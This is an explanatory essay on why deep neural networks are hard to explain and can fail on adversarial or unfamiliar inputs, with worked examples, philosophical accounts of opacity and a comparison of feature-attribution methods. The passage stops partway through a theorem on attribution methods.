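# Deep opacity in neural networks: why their behaviour is hard to explain afterwards and why they fail on adversarial and unfamiliar inputs

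## How a deep network computes, learns and is tested

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. A training procedure sets these numbers, rather than a person, by adjusting them a little at a time until the function's outputs match a large collection of examples. A *deep* network passes its input through many successive stages of calculation. People now use deep networks to sort medical images, score loan applications and write software.

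An engineer can print out every parameter of a large neural network and still be unable to explain a given output. The philosopher Vincent Müller uses the term *deep opacity* for cases where even an expert's best effort would not help. A network that does very well on its tests can also fail on inputs that someone has altered to mislead it, or on data from a hospital or year that its training examples did not cover. Both problems are easier to understand with some knowledge of how a network works, and a network small enough to calculate by hand has most of the same basic parts.

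### A network worked by hand

The usual notation for a network is $f(x; \theta)$, where $x$ is the input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and $\theta$ (theta) is the list of all the parameters. The semicolon separates the input, which changes with every use, from the parameters, which stay fixed after training.

Take a staircase light with two switches, wired so that the light is on when exactly one switch is up. Write 1 for up and 0 for down. The network has to output 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. This task, exclusive-or, is a classroom standard: Kang teaches it in lecture slides at Seoul National University with the arrangement used here, two inputs feeding two *hidden units* that feed one output. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. That last operation,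 $\max(0, z)$, is the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. One choice of parameters that does the job is

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad f = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

With both switches up, the first hidden unit gives $1 + 1 = 2$, the second gives $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, and the output is $2 - 2 \times 1 = 0$. The light is off, as it should be. All four cases come out right:

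| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This network has nine parameters: four weights from the inputs to the hidden units, one constant for each of the two hidden units, two weights from the hidden units to the output, and a constant for the output, which here is zero. The two hidden units form a *layer*. A deep network stacks many layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs.

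The task is impossible without the ReLU. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so a stack of layers with no ReLU reduces to a single linear formula. For any linear formula, the outputs at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as the outputs at (1,0) and (0,1). The task requires the first two outputs to be low and the other two to be high, so no linear formula can do it.

The inputs can also take values other than 0 and 1. The output depends only on the sum $x_1 + x_2$. It rises from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as the sum goes from 1 to 2. If an output above 0.5 counts as "on", the answer is "on" exactly when the sum lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The points where the answer changes form the network's *decision boundary*, which here consists of two parallel lines. Moving from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.76, 0.76) crosses one of them, because the output falls from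 0.6 to 0.48 and the answer changes from "on" to "off". A photograph classifier also has a decision boundary, but it can't be drawn because it lies in a space with one dimension for every pixel value.

### Training

Training starts from a measure of how wrong the network is, the *loss*. A simple choice is the squared difference between the output and the correct answer $t$, averaged over the $n$ training examples:

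$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( f(x_i; \theta) - t_i \right)^2.$$

Suppose the weight on $h_2$ starts at −1 instead of −2. The network still gives the right output for three of the four switch settings, but with both switches up it gives $2 - 1 = 1$ instead of 0. The average loss is $1/4 = 0.25$. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to the weight, which is 0.5. Raising the weight by 0.01 would therefore raise the loss by about 0.005, so the procedure lowers the weight. If each step is half the slope, the first step moves the weight from −1 to −1.25, which reduces the faulty output from 1 to 0.75 and the loss to about 0.14. Each further step removes a quarter of the remaining error, and the weight approaches −2.

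That calculation held the other eight parameters fixed. Real training computes a slope for every parameter (the full list of slopes is the *gradient*) and adjusts all the parameters together, usually on a small batch of examples at a time. The same principle applies to a language model. The examples are stretches of text, the output is a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one), and the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

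During training, nobody decides what a parameter is for; the procedure only adjusts parameters to reduce the loss. A person can see afterwards that the −2 in the staircase network cancels the first hidden unit when both switches are up, but only because the network is tiny.

### Testing

A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a network will do well on new ones, because a network with enough parameters can fit each example individually, quirks included. A network *overfits* when it matches the training examples more closely than it matches the source they came from. Developers therefore hold back some data from training and measure the error on it.

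Predicting future performance from a test score relies on an assumption about where the data come from. In the standard setting, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* explains for students, the training and test data are drawn independently from the same *distribution*, meaning a source that produces inputs and their correct answers with fixed probabilities. If the data met in use also come from that source, a test is strong evidence of how the network will perform. For example, if a network errs on 5 per cent of 10,000 independent test examples, its true error rate is within about 0.4 percentage points of that figure, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. This holds whether or not anyone understands how the network works.

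Without some such assumption the guarantee is gone entirely. Lecturers at the University of British Columbia make the point with an extreme case: an adversary takes the training data and flips every label, so that whatever the model learned is now wrong. The staircase offers a less contrived one. Here is a second network of the same shape:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1), \qquad f = h_1 + h_2.$$

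It outputs the difference between the two switches, ignoring the sign, and it also gets all four settings right. If the source only produces switches that are fully up or fully down, this difference network and the earlier sum network both score perfectly in training and testing, however long the test goes on. With both switches set halfway, at (0.5, 0.5), the sum network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0. The training data fit both networks equally well, so the output at this setting depends on which of the two sets of parameters training happened to reach.

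There is some dispute about how far from its training examples a real network can be trusted. *Deep Learning with Python*, a textbook from Manning, says that deep networks work by interpolating between training samples, and so can handle only inputs very close to those samples. This is hard to test for a model trained on a large part of the public internet, because "close" could cover a great deal and outsiders cannot see the training data.

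The same secrecy also weakens the tests. The British Columbia lecturers' "golden rule" is that test data must not influence training in any way. If a test's questions were in the training data, a high score may only measure memory. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models, and found that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports.

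This assumption can fail in two ways. An *adversarial input* is an input that someone chooses in order to make a model err. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of the data developers used to train and test a model and that of the data it receives in use.

### The size of current models

ResNet, an image classifier that was standard by 2018, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018, *Explaining Explanations*). Language models are now far larger. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that developed it, reports that its successor has 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026).

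Not all of those parameters are used in every calculation. Both models are *mixtures of experts*, which contain many interchangeable blocks and a small routing component that picks a few of them for each token. The router in Kimi K3 picks 16 of 896 blocks. According to Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, about 104 billion parameters are active for any one token, which is under 4 per cent of the total. This makes the model cheaper to run, but anyone trying to explain its behaviour across many inputs still has to account for all 2.8 trillion parameters and the router.

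These figures are available because Moonshot AI publishes its models' parameters for anyone to download. Most makers of frontier models do not disclose even the number of parameters. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. In the chapter's data, which run to February 2026 and so predate Kimi K3, reported counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years. This probably understates the real growth, because the data no longer include counts from the largest developers. Kimi concedes that K3 trails the strongest proprietary models overall, so the open models whose size is known are not quite the most capable.

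Disclosure seems to be getting worse. The average score in the index by Wan and colleagues fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that drop comes from changes to the index, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new and several of the old ones became stricter. But some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Such secrecy is separate from opacity in Müller's sense. A company could end the secrecy by publishing everything, but this wouldn't help its own engineers explain an output, because they already have the parameters.

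### Kinds of explanation

Some models need no separate explanation. Suppose a lender adds 30 points for a steady job and 20 for a clean repayment record, subtracts 10 for each existing loan, and lends to anyone with 40 points or more. An applicant who is refused can redo the sum and see why. Such a model has *built-in interpretability*, which means it is simple enough, or its designers have laid it out clearly enough, that people can understand its decisions by reading it. Gilpin and colleagues also include some neural networks in this category, including those with *attention*, a component that assigns weights to parts of the input and so leaves a record of which information passed through. However, they note that designers do not train these weights to be readable by people.

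A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after training. The procedure might fit a simpler model that behaves like the original, or mark the regions of an image that most affected the result. Because the explanation is separate from the model, it can be wrong about what the model computes. Its *faithfulness* is how well it matches that computation. This is hardly an issue for the lender's points table, which is both the model and its explanation.

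Explanations also differ in how much behaviour they cover. A *local* explanation accounts for one output, or for the outputs on inputs close to a given one. A *global* explanation accounts for the model's behaviour on every input. In the staircase example, the sum network outputs 0.7 at both (0.3, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.4). The correct local explanation at (0.3, 0.4) is that increasing either input by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. At (0.9, 0.4), the same increase lowers the output by 0.1. Someone who applied the first explanation to (0.9, 0.4) would predict an output of 1.3 instead of 0.7.

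Gilpin and colleagues measure explanations by their *interpretability*, how well a person can understand them, and their *completeness*, how well they let a person anticipate what the system will do and in how many situations. Listing every parameter and operation explains any network completely, but improving an explanation on one scale tends to worsen it on the other. They give the example of DeepRED, which converts a trained network into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The trees follow the original network closely, but they can grow very large, and building them takes a lot of time and memory.

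The staircase network does not face this trade-off, because the short description "on when the inputs add up to between 0.5 and 1.5" gives the right classification for every possible input. Nobody has such a description for a model the size of Kimi K3, and reading through all its parameters at one per second would take almost 89,000 years.

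## What "deep opacity" means

Philosophers of science were arguing about opacity in computer simulations before deep networks became common. A climate model does more arithmetic than anyone could check, which raises the question of what entitles a scientist to believe its result. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave a definition that later writers on AI took up. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Roughly, these are the parts X would need to know about to be justified in relying on the output. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X could never know them all, given what kind of being X is. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to people.

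On this definition, opacity is a relation between a process and a person at a particular time, so a process can be opaque to someone at one time and not at another. Humphreys says the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an exact formula for equations that scientists now have to simulate. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "opacity" can refer to a property of the system or to the situation of the people dealing with it. Discussions of AI often fail to distinguish these two meanings.

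In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) revised the definition. They treat the relevant elements as the steps of a justification, which X may not know either because X lacks access to them or because X can't *survey* them, meaning check them all in a finite time. Their easy case is a program that prints "hello world", where someone who already understands the processor's basic circuits can justify every step. Moonshot AI's engineers have access to all 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3, but they can't survey them. Durán and Formanek think evidence of reliability can still justify believing a computer's results when a survey is impossible.

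A program's log can be hard to understand because there is so much to read, and reading it line by line may not show how the parts combine. The speed of the calculations, which Humphreys also mentions, is a distraction. As Creel notes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, even trivial calculations happen too fast to follow, and a programmer can read the log afterwards. Creel distinguishes between knowing which algorithm a program carries out, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened in one run on particular hardware and data. For a neural network, the code that multiplies inputs by weights is fairly short, and an engineer can log any run, but experts don't know the algorithm, meaning the rule the network learned for turning pictures into labels.

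Some opacity has simpler causes. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article on machine learning distinguished three sources, which Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, list as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the way algorithms operate at the scale of application. A court order could end the secrecy and a statistics course would help with the illiteracy, but neither would fix the problem of scale, which Burrell traces to a mismatch between optimisation over very many dimensions and the way people reason. Facchini and Termine think Burrell's account still ties opacity too closely to how the system works. For example, a molecular biologist who wants to know how a mutation causes a disease may find a decision tree as opaque as a deep network, because neither describes the mechanism in the cell.

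### Müller's three levels

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity by who lacks the knowledge and whether they could get it. He begins with the everyday demand that people justify their decisions. An applicant whose bank says only that "the system has decided" wants reasons, and a causal history of the calculation would not supply them. He distinguishes three levels:

- *Shallow opacity*: the applicant does not know how the system reached its decision, but the bank could find out if it wanted to.
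- *Standard opacity*, the usual "black box": the bank's analysts do not know either.
- *Deep opacity*: the analysts cannot possibly know, even with the best efforts.

The line between standard and deep opacity is less firm than it looks. Müller first describes standard opacity as what analysts do not know, then adds that it also concerns what they can know "even after research". Deep opacity is a separate level only if some argument shows that no research could help.

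His argument for this is about data. Hospitals used to discard most of the monitoring data from premature babies, keeping readings at intervals or using the stream only to trigger alarms. When researchers analysed the whole stream, they found signs of potentially fatal conditions that appeared before any symptoms. Before that analysis, an expert could not have told the hospital that the data contained those signs. Similarly, people have released databases they believed to be anonymous, and others later found ways to identify the individuals in them. Müller argues that analysts can know what one method reveals in one dataset, but not what future methods will reveal or what they could learn by combining it with other data. He concludes that they cannot justify an answer to a question such as "Is this data anonymous?"

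Müller describes a technique which shows that "cannot possibly" is sometimes too strong even for data. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have evaded tax. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails tosses again to pick "yes" or "no" at random. An evader says "yes" with probability $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$, and anyone else with probability 0.25. A recorded "yes" therefore multiplies the odds that this person evaded tax by three, and no future method can extract more from it. The survey can still be used to estimate how common evasion is. If 40 per cent of people say "yes", the true share $p$ satisfies $0.25 + 0.5p = 0.4$, so it is about 30 per cent. The designers can justify a claim about every future method without knowing what the methods are, because they limited what the data could reveal before collecting it.

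Müller's abstract defines deep opacity as analysts being unable to know what "the system might do", but his argument concerns what someone might find in a dataset. Applying the term to a network's behaviour, such as what a classifier will do with the next image, takes a further step that he does not supply. The step could go like this:

1. The network's outputs depend on very many parameters.
2. The inputs it will receive are open-ended, and other people choose some of them.
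3. No summary short enough for a person to grasp is faithful to the network on all of those inputs.
4. Therefore no expert can justify a general claim about what the network might do.

### Whether size makes a network opaque

Any large network has many parameters, but it is less obvious that they are what makes it opaque, since networks have other unusual properties. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, tests five such properties against two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts cannot tell, by inspecting it, why it gives a certain output for a given input. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how the training data produced its parameters. These correspond to two ways a doctor might defend a cancer diagnosis, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by saying that past patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

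His test adds one property to a kind of model that people find transparent when it is small, such as a decision tree or a *naive Bayes* classifier, which weighs the evidence from each input separately and combines the results. If the model becomes opaque, the property is sufficient for opacity.

| Property | Case that decides it | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
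| Size: very many parameters | A decision tree with a million nested conditions | Yes | No |
| Continuity: values vary smoothly | A small naive Bayes classifier, which works with probabilities | No | No |
| Nonlinearity: the output is not a weighted sum | A short rule that picks out red cylinders and blue boxes | No | No |
| Instrumentality: internal variables have no preset meaning | Treating "mass" as shorthand for volume times density | No | No |
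| Incrementality: training goes batch by batch | The same data in another order gives other parameters | No | Yes, unless every order leads to the same result |

The cylinder rule is the exclusive-or pattern again, so the staircase network illustrates the same point about nonlinearity. To illustrate the effect of size, Søgaard imagines a classifier of film reviews. One can explain its verdict on a short review by saying that four positive words outweighed two negative ones. As the reviews get longer, the list of relevant words becomes too long for anyone to hold in short-term memory. He then proposes that no small model is inference-opaque, but admits that he has no proof that size is the only sufficient source of this opacity.

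Søgaard counts a linear model with a million weights as opaque. The philosopher John Zerilli, whose 2022 paper Søgaard discusses, would call it intelligible but not fathomable, since a person can inspect any part of it but cannot take in the whole at once. Søgaard rejects this distinction because it makes linearity the test of intelligibility, and some very simple decision rules are nonlinear.

The linear model is a problem for the argument about behaviour, whoever is right about the word. Suppose it scores loan applicants and every input runs from 0 to 1. If the weight on existing debt is negative, extra debt lowers the score of every possible applicant, with the other inputs unchanged. The highest score anyone could get is the constant plus the sum of the positive weights, which a computer can add up in well under a second. Experts can justify these general claims even though no one could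 hold the model in mind. In the staircase network, by contrast, turning up one switch can raise or lower the output, depending on the other switch. Having very many parameters seems to block general claims only when the parameters' effects depend on each other in this way.

Boge (2022), in *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament*, argues that deep networks are opaque in two ways. One concerns how training changes the network in response to data, and the other concerns what the network learned. Boge claims that the second is unique to deep networks and does not reduce to the first. He is concerned about scientific understanding, because a network may predict a phenomenon well without helping anyone explain it. Emily Sullivan had attributed this problem to uncertainty about how such models connect to scientific evidence, rather than to opacity itself, and Boge replied that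 her account does not go far enough.

Søgaard replies that large models of other kinds are just as hard to read, and that a hidden unit is only a combination of inputs, as mass is a combination of volume and density. The mass example seems too easy, because physicists already have a concept of mass, while nothing in training makes a hidden unit match a concept that anyone has. Søgaard would say that the difficult combinations are difficult because they involve so many inputs, so the problem is still size. If he is right, a sufficiently small copy of the network would be readable, but it might not be if the missing concepts are a separate problem.

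A two-parameter network trained on shuffled data shows the difference between the two kinds of opacity. Its output is $wx + b$, and both parameters start at zero. After each example, training adds half the error to $b$ and half the error times $x$ to $w$. The two training examples have inputs 1 and 0, and the correct output for both is 1. If training takes the input 1 first, one pass gives $w = 0.5$ and $b = 0.75$. In the other order, it gives $w = 0.25$ and $b = 0.75$. With repeated passes, this difference fades as both runs approach $w = 0$ and $b = 1$, which is the exception in the last row of the table. In a deep network, different orders can lead to different final parameters. With thousands of examples and no record of their order, nobody could say how the parameters came about. A developer who saved the order could replay the training and access the steps, but they would still be hard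 to survey.

Anyone can draw this network's graph and read off its output for every input, no matter how opaque its training was. Training-opacity matters to someone asking whose records shaped a model, but it gives little support for conclusions about what the model might do.

### Open-ended inputs and faithful summaries

A digital system has a finite number of possible inputs of any given length, but usually too many to test. There are $2^{784}$ black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, or about $10^{236}$. Designers can sometimes limit the possible inputs. If the staircase switches cannot rest halfway, for example, there are only four inputs, and the four rows of the table in the previous section describe the network's behaviour completely. A public chatbot accepts far too many inputs to list in this way. Its users also choose what to type, so someone looking for an error may quickly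 find one that random testing would find once in a billion tries.

This leaves the premise that no graspable summary is faithful on all inputs, which is the weakest of the three. Søgaard describes the task of summarising a network as a trade-off between abstraction and faithfulness, like that of summarising *The Lord of the Rings* on one page or on half a page. In symbols, given a network $f$, the task is to find a simpler model $g$ that minimises

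$$D(f, g) + \lambda\, |g|,$$

where $D$ measures how far the outputs of $g$ depart from those of $f$, $|g|$ is the size of $g$, and $\lambda$ sets how much brevity is worth. Much depends on which inputs go into $D$. The staircase's difference network would be a perfect summary of the sum network on the test data but a bad one with the switches halfway, and the premise concerns all inputs.

A shorter summary of a network can still be too long for a person to grasp. Søgaard cites methods that remove 19 out of 20 parameters with little loss in performance, but this would still leave 50,000 parameters in a network of a million. Removing the same fraction from Kimi K3 would leave 140 billion.

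A counting argument partly supports the premise. Twenty on-off switches have $2^{20}$, or about a million, settings, so there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ possible rules for which settings turn on a light. A 1,000-word description takes about 50,000 bits of text, which allows only about $2^{50{,}000}$ descriptions, so almost every rule has no exact description that short. But training fits a network to highly structured data rather than picking a rule at random, and the result may be simpler than its parameter count suggests. Proofs that exact explanations are hard to compute also support the premise, though worst-case proofs don't show how hard a particular network is to explain.

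A *cryptographic hash* shows that a short process can lack a useful summary. SHA-256, for example, turns a file into a string of 256 bits through a published series of simple operations. Changing one letter in the file typically changes about half of the bits, in no pattern that anyone has found. A patient person could check one short run by hand, but nobody knows an essentially simpler way to get the output than doing the calculation. Creel allows for such cases, where a system's output can't be predicted without completing its computation. Whether the hash is inference-opaque depends on whether listing every step counts as explaining why it gave that output. If it doesn't, size is not the only source of opacity, although Søgaard's hypothesis was about learned models and a hash has no trained parameters.

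The hash also shows that the conclusion does not follow from the premises. Experts can make general claims about the hash without a summary of its behaviour. For example, its output always has 256 bits, and the same file always gives the same output. Likewise, the output of the staircase's sum network never exceeds 1, even if the switches can rest anywhere. Engineers can also make a general claim true by adding a safeguard outside the network. If a separate program blocks every payment above £1,000, no larger payment goes out, whatever the network outputs.

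The argument works better for claims that depend on what the outputs mean, such as that a chatbot will never help a user commit fraud. Nobody understands a large language model well enough to justify this claim for every possible conversation. Testing doesn't justify it either, because users aren't limited to the kinds of conversation the tests were drawn from. But this shows only what experts cannot do now. Durán and Formanek's programmer can ignore the inside of a circuit that adds two digits because she already knows what it does, and researchers might one day describe parts of a network in a similar way. In Müller's terms, there is a strong case that large networks have standard opacity, but it is a conjecture that their behaviour is deeply opaque, and proving it would require proving the premise about summaries.

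### The comparison with human judgement

People cannot fully explain their decisions either. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers is a double standard, and Müller grants that human abilities here are "not too impressive". Søgaard describes a doctor, Mary, who by an unlikely coincidence has only seen sleep apnea in patients with bushy eyebrows. She diagnoses it in Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows and noticed her looking at them. Mary may not know whether the eyebrows influenced her, so asking her won't settle it. Nobody can recover all the past cases that shaped her judgement, and she may have forgotten them.

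An engineer could print out every calculation behind the network's diagnosis and could have kept the whole training record. Søgaard concludes that networks are in practice less opaque than people, and even that in a sense they "are not opaque at all". He has a point about access, since an engineer could also run Eric's case again with thinner eyebrows and compare the results, which no one can do with Mary. But nobody can survey a complete printout, so the comparison favours networks less than it first seems to.

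A common reply is that people can do more about a bad decision when a human made it. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* accepts that human institutions have always been opaque, but argues that people can question a flawed human judgement, appeal against it and sometimes overturn it. They have much less room to do this when an algorithm makes millions of decisions a day. This reply is more about institutions than knowledge, and a government could address part of it by giving people a right of appeal to a human official.

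A single mind may also be the wrong comparison. *On Humphreys Opacity, Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), a post on the academic group blog Crooked Timber, agrees that human minds are often opaque to each other in Humphreys's sense, and treats such opacity as a practical question of whether an output is worth the effort of checking how it came about. But the post focuses on language models that organisations use in administrative work, where they replace steps that someone could have examined. A benefits office that decides a claim by hand may leave a file of forms, notes and signatures, which an auditor can follow even if every official is as opaque as Mary.

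Müller expects people who use a system to be able to justify the decisions they base on it, to a degree that suits the stakes. He does not ask anyone for full transparency. If Mary relied on an image classifier, Eric could still ask her about the eyebrows. To answer, she would need some account of which parts of his photograph affected the result, but the classifier would output only a label and a score.

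## Explaining one output by its input features

If Mary could see which parts of Eric's photograph had raised the classifier's score, she would know whether to worry about the eyebrows. A *feature attribution* is an explanation that gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. Researchers calculate these numbers with several formulas, which can give different results for the same model and input, even for a loan model with only two inputs.

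Let $x_1$ be an applicant's income and $x_2$ her repayment record, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's score is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.1 + 0.2\,x_1 + 0.6\,x_1 x_2^2,$$

and the lender approves any score of at least 0.6. Ana is at the top of both scales, so she scores 0.9. Someone at the bottom of both scores 0.1.

### Five methods on one loan model

The *gradient* method takes the slope of the output with respect to each input, at the applicant's own values:

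$$\phi_j = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x).$$

Training also uses slopes, but with respect to the parameters. Ana's slopes are 0.8 for income and 1.2 for her repayment record, so lowering her record by 0.01 would lower her score by about 0.012 points. A *saliency map* shows the slope at every pixel of an image classifier's input. Slopes only describe the effect of small changes to the input, so if the output has levelled off, a pixel can have a slope of zero even though blacking it out would change the answer. Two common variants are SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes over noisy copies of the input, and gradient × input, which multiplies each slope by the input's value.

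*LIME* (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) doesn't need access to the parameters. It runs the model on many altered copies $x'$ of the input and fits a weighted sum to the results:

$$\min_{b,\,\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x'}\!\left[\left(b + \beta \cdot x' - f(x')\right)^2\right] + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2.$$

The fitted slopes $\beta$ are the explanation. The last term discourages large slopes, and I leave it out below by setting $\lambda$ to zero. The choice of neighbourhood, meaning where the copies lie, can by itself change which feature has the larger slope. If all the copies are very close to Ana, the slopes approach the gradient's 0.8 for income and 1.2 for the repayment record. If the copies are the four extreme applicants (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), who score 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9, the best fit has slopes of 0.5 for income and 0.3 for the repayment record.

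*SHAP* borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are features. A feature that has not yet joined the team takes its value from a *baseline*, which may be one reference input or random draws from the training data. The Shapley value is the average change in the output when the feature joins, over all the orders in which the features could join:

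$$\phi_j = \mathbb{E}_{X}\!\left[\sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\Big(f(x_{S \cup \{j\}}, X) - f(x_S, X)\Big)\right].$$

Here $p$ is the number of features, $S$ is the set of features already added, and $f(x_S, X)$ is the output when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values.

With (0,0) as the baseline, Ana's features can be added in two orders. If income comes first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, and her repayment record then adds 0.6. If the repayment record comes first, it leaves the score at 0.1, and income then adds 0.8. Averaging over the two orders gives income a Shapley value of $(0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5$ and the repayment record a value of $(0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3$.

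*Integrated Gradients* also starts from a baseline $b$. It moves in a straight line from there to the input, averages each slope along the way, and multiplies by the distance that the feature moved:

$$\phi_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

On Ana's path both inputs equal $\alpha$. The income slope, $0.2 + 0.6\alpha^2$, and the repayment slope, $1.2\alpha^2$, both average 0.4.

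| Method | Income | Repayment record |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| LIME, copies very close to Ana | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| LIME, four extreme applicants | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| SHAP, baseline (0,0) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0,0) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A *counterfactual explanation* has a different form. It states a small change to the input that would have changed the output:

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge 0.6,$$

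where $d$ measures the size of the change. Suppose Ben has the top income but a repayment record of 0.5. He scores 0.45, and the lender turns him down. His income can't go any higher, so the smallest change that helps is a repayment record of about 0.71. The lender can check this by running the model once on the altered application, and no attribution in the table is so easy to verify. However, the explanation only covers the one altered input. In the staircase's sum network, turning both switches up from 0.2 to 0.4 puts the light on, but turning them up to 0.9 leaves it off.

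### Disagreement in practice

Data scientists run into such conflicts at work. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled two explanations of a loan denial that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it.

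The team then compared six methods (LIME, a version of SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, gradient × input and SmoothGrad) on models for four datasets. For a classifier of news articles, they compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words held the same rank in both lists. COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants, has only seven features, but 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked them in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Results on images depended heavily on the size of the features. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP on large patches and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on single pixels.

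The study's best-known figure is that 86 per cent of practitioners either resolve disagreements by an arbitrary rule or don't know how to. The figure is based on 14 people, of whom seven had a personal rule (such as using a favourite method), five gave no way of deciding, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

Disagreement doesn't by itself show that any method is faulty, since every number in Ana's table follows correctly from its formula. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that their explainers agree more, but agreement is little evidence that the explanations are right, because two methods can agree and both be misleading.

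Retraining a model can also change its explanation. If income and rent rise together, two equally accurate models can rely on different ones, and a faithful ranking of the features will put income first for one model and rent first for the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, shows that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features overlap like this. Averaging over many retrained models makes the ranking stable, but the ranking then no longer orders the overlapping features among themselves.

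### The impossibility theorem

One way to choose a method is by its mathematical properties, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients share two that sound desirable. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_{j} \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X}[f(X)].$$

For Ana, 0.5 + 0.3 and 0.4 + 0.4 both equal 0.9 − 0.1. A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, it gives each feature the same attribution as it would if that feature's function were the whole model.

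*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a method with both properties can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves near an input. People do use attributions for this. For example, the paper cites a 2021 study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result.

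The problem already appears with one feature, where completeness leaves no freedom at all: the attribution is $f(x)$ minus the average output. If both are 0.6, the attribution is zero. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the applicant's income is 0.5, and the lender might have any of these models:

$$f = 0.6, \qquad f = 0.35 + 0.5x, \qquad f = 0.85 - 0.5x.$$

The flat, rising and falling models each output 0.6 on average and also at an income of 0.5, so income gets an attribution of zero in all three. Yet a higher income would leave the score unchanged in the flat model, increase it in the rising model and decrease it in the falling model.

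This applicant has exactly the average income, which may look like a special case. For straight-line models it is one, because at any other income the attribution would reveal the slope. A neural network can bend, though. Take an income of 0 as the baseline, an applicant at 0.9, and two small networks:

$$f_{\text{up}} = 0.6 - 0.125x + 1.125\max(0,\, x - 0.8),$$
$$f_{\text{down}} = 0.6 + 0.125x - 1.125\max(0,\, x - 0.8).$$

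Both networks output 0.6 at an income of 0 and at an income of 0.9, so income again gets an attribution of zero. Around 0.9, raising income by 0.01 raises one network's score by 0.01 and lowers the other's by the same amount.

The theorem extends this to any input and any pair of behaviours. Imagine a user who sees only the attribution and has to report whether the model is rising or falling near $x$. She may toss coins, so let $h$ be the probability that she reports "falling" when she sees a particular attribution. Her *specificity* is the probability of a correct report that she can guarantee for every rising model, and her *sensitivity* is the corresponding guarantee for every falling model. For any complete and linear method,

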